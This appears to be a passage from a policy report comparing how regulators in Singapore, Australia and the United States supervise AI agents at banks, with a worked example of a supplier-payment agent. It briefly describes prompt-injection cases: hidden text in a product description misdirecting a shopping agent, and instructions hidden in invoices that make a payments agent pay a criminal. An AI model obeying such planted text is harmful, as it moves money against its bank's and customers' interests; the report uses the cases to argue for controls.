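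Commonwealth Bank, which APRA supervises, announced its fraud agent six days before the letter. A person approves each fraud rule, so the bank has a good answer if asked how it controls that agent. It would need a different answer for its swarm of agents that talk to scammers, since nobody could approve 350,000 exchanges one at a time.

### The United States: guidance that leaves agents out

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2.

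The US guidance on model risk excludes agents and generative AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's bulletin, quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk.

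There is a reasonable case for excluding agents. Traditional validation compares a model's predictions with what later happened, and an agent that can take a different route each time is hard to test that way. Including agents might have led banks to spend a lot of money on tests that revealed little. After their experience with the 2011 guidance, the authorities also had reason to worry that examiners would enforce any advice on agents too rigidly.

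As a result, US banks have less official advice on agents than on much simpler software. In the earlier loan example, SR 26-2 would cover a large bank's loan-default model but not the agent that chooses which documents to read and whom to email, even though the agent is the part that can do something unexpected.

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, contains no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the authorities state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. Linklaters describes almost the opposite process, in which a voluntary text gradually becomes a test of compliance.

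KPMG describes generative AI and agents as outside the "formal scope" of the guidance, but a bank's general duties still apply, so it cannot run them without controls. US authorities can act against any "unsafe or unsound" banking practice, and giving an agent unlimited access to payments could easily qualify. Consumer protection and fair lending laws also apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. These duties do not amount to a general rule that a person must approve what an agent does.

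More specific advice may follow. The three authorities planned to ask the public for information about generative AI and agents, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. That month, Campbell reported that Bowman was working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking, including the use of AI. Her roles at both the Federal Reserve and the Financial Stability Board put her in a good position to bring the 12 practices into US supervision, but she seems unlikely to turn them into strict requirements.

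### Five questions for each country

| Question | Singapore | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document bind? | No, but MAS expects firms to meet it | No, but it concerns duties under binding standards | No |
| Does it name agents? | Yes, it covers them | Yes, it covers them | Only to exclude them |
| Does it require human approval? | No reported rule for every action; human oversight was among the proposed controls | No new requirement | No |
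| Who is accountable? | The board of directors and senior managers; the firm also answers for suppliers' AI | The board of directors and named executives | The bank and its management, under general law |
| What happens on a breach? | A worse assessment by MAS | Closer supervision, and possibly enforcement of existing duties | No criticism for departing from SR 26-2, but possible action against unsafe practices |

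Freas and colleagues see "increasing convergence" among major regulators, including those in the United States and Singapore, while CRA sees international approaches to model and AI risk becoming "increasingly divergent". Both are partly right. Authorities in many countries recommend similar governance, such as clear responsibilities and good records, but they differ in how strongly they press firms to follow that advice and in whether they give any advice on agents.

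The last row of the table may matter less than it seems, because all three countries have penalized banks heavily for breaches of general duties. In 2018 APRA made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital after an inquiry criticized its governance and culture. The OCC fined Citibank $400 million in 2020 over weak risk management and data governance. In 2023 MAS raised the extra capital requirement for DBS, Singapore's largest bank, to about S$1.6 billion after the bank's digital services failed repeatedly.

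None of these cases was about AI, but they show that a supervisor does not need a rule about agents to punish a bank whose agents cause serious harm. Specific guidance is more useful before any harm occurs, when the bank can use it to learn what the supervisor will look for.

### Action since 15 October

As of early December 2026, no known rule, guideline or letter from the authorities in Singapore, Australia or the United States cited the October guidance. The Bank of Japan posted a notice of the final report on its website, but the notice was not a decision to apply the practices in Japan.

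Seven weeks is too short to conclude much from this. MAS had only just finished its own guidelines, and authorities usually consult for months before they change a rule. Examiners could also be using the guidance in private meetings with banks, which would leave no public record.

Singapore took new steps on agents in November, building on a project that Lim (2026) reported in July in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* on 18 November, Gan (2026), Singapore's deputy prime minister and the chair of MAS, made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for financial services. The next day, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that MAS would develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help firms establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate.

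Customers may soon send their own agents to banks, a problem that the protocol addresses and the June draft mostly leaves aside. If a customer's shopping agent asks a bank to pay $200 for shoes, the bank needs to know which agent is asking, whether it acts for that customer and whether the customer allowed it to spend that much. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, said many financial institutions had not yet set terms or channels for such access.

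A protocol like this could stop an impostor, but not an attack on a genuine agent. Even with a valid identity and a purchase within its $200 limit, the customer's shopping agent could buy the wrong shoes because of hidden text in a product description, as in the earlier test of Google's payments protocol.

### One agent in three countries

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets uses the supplier agent in Singapore, Sydney and New York. The bank buys the agent's language model from an outside company. A separate statistical model scores each invoice for fraud risk, and the agent sends high-scoring invoices to a person.

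In Singapore, the bank has until October 2027 to decide who is responsible for the agent and to bring it into its systems for managing AI risk. It then has another year to show that its life-cycle controls, including human oversight, work. The bank is also responsible for the language model it bought. If the AI company changed the model and the agent began to misread invoices, MAS would expect the bank to have planned for that. The bank could rerun a few hundred old invoices after each update before letting the agent pay new ones.

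In Sydney the bank gets no such transition period, because APRA's letter concerns duties that already apply. The bank should be ready for APRA to ask the responsible executive how much money the agent could send before anyone stopped it, and when staff last tested the kill switch. An executive who could only repeat the AI company's assurances would reveal the gap APRA warned about. The bank would have to prepare these answers now, with less detailed guidance on agents than MAS may provide by 2028.

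In New York, the bank has to treat the parts of the system separately, because SR 26-2 covers the fraud score but not the language model or the agent. The authorities expect SR 26-2 to be most useful where a model supports a significant part of the business, so a score that checks cleaning bills may need only a light review. For the agent, the bank has to choose its own controls and be able to defend them as safe and sound. It could take them from the October guidance and cite that guidance if an examiner asked how it chose them.

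Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a series of invoices, and the agent pays out $76,000 in each city. Supervisors are unlikely to act over a loss of that size. But if the bank had given the same permissions to an agent that handles customers' savings, each authority might ask about those permissions. APRA could ask whether the named executive had taken reasonable steps. MAS could compare its guidelines with the bank's controls, though until October 2028 the bank could reply that the life-cycle expectations were not yet due. A US examiner would have to rely on the bank's general duties, because there is no national text on agents to cite.

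The bank would probably build one version of the agent for all three countries. The controls that would have limited the loss, such as a daily total and a check of every account number against the register, cost little more in three countries than in one. It would make sense to use the same limits everywhere and vary the records, the deadlines and the person who answers to the supervisor. A bank that operates only in the United States has less reason to adopt these controls, so any effect of the October guidance in the United States may appear first at banks that also answer to supervisors abroad.
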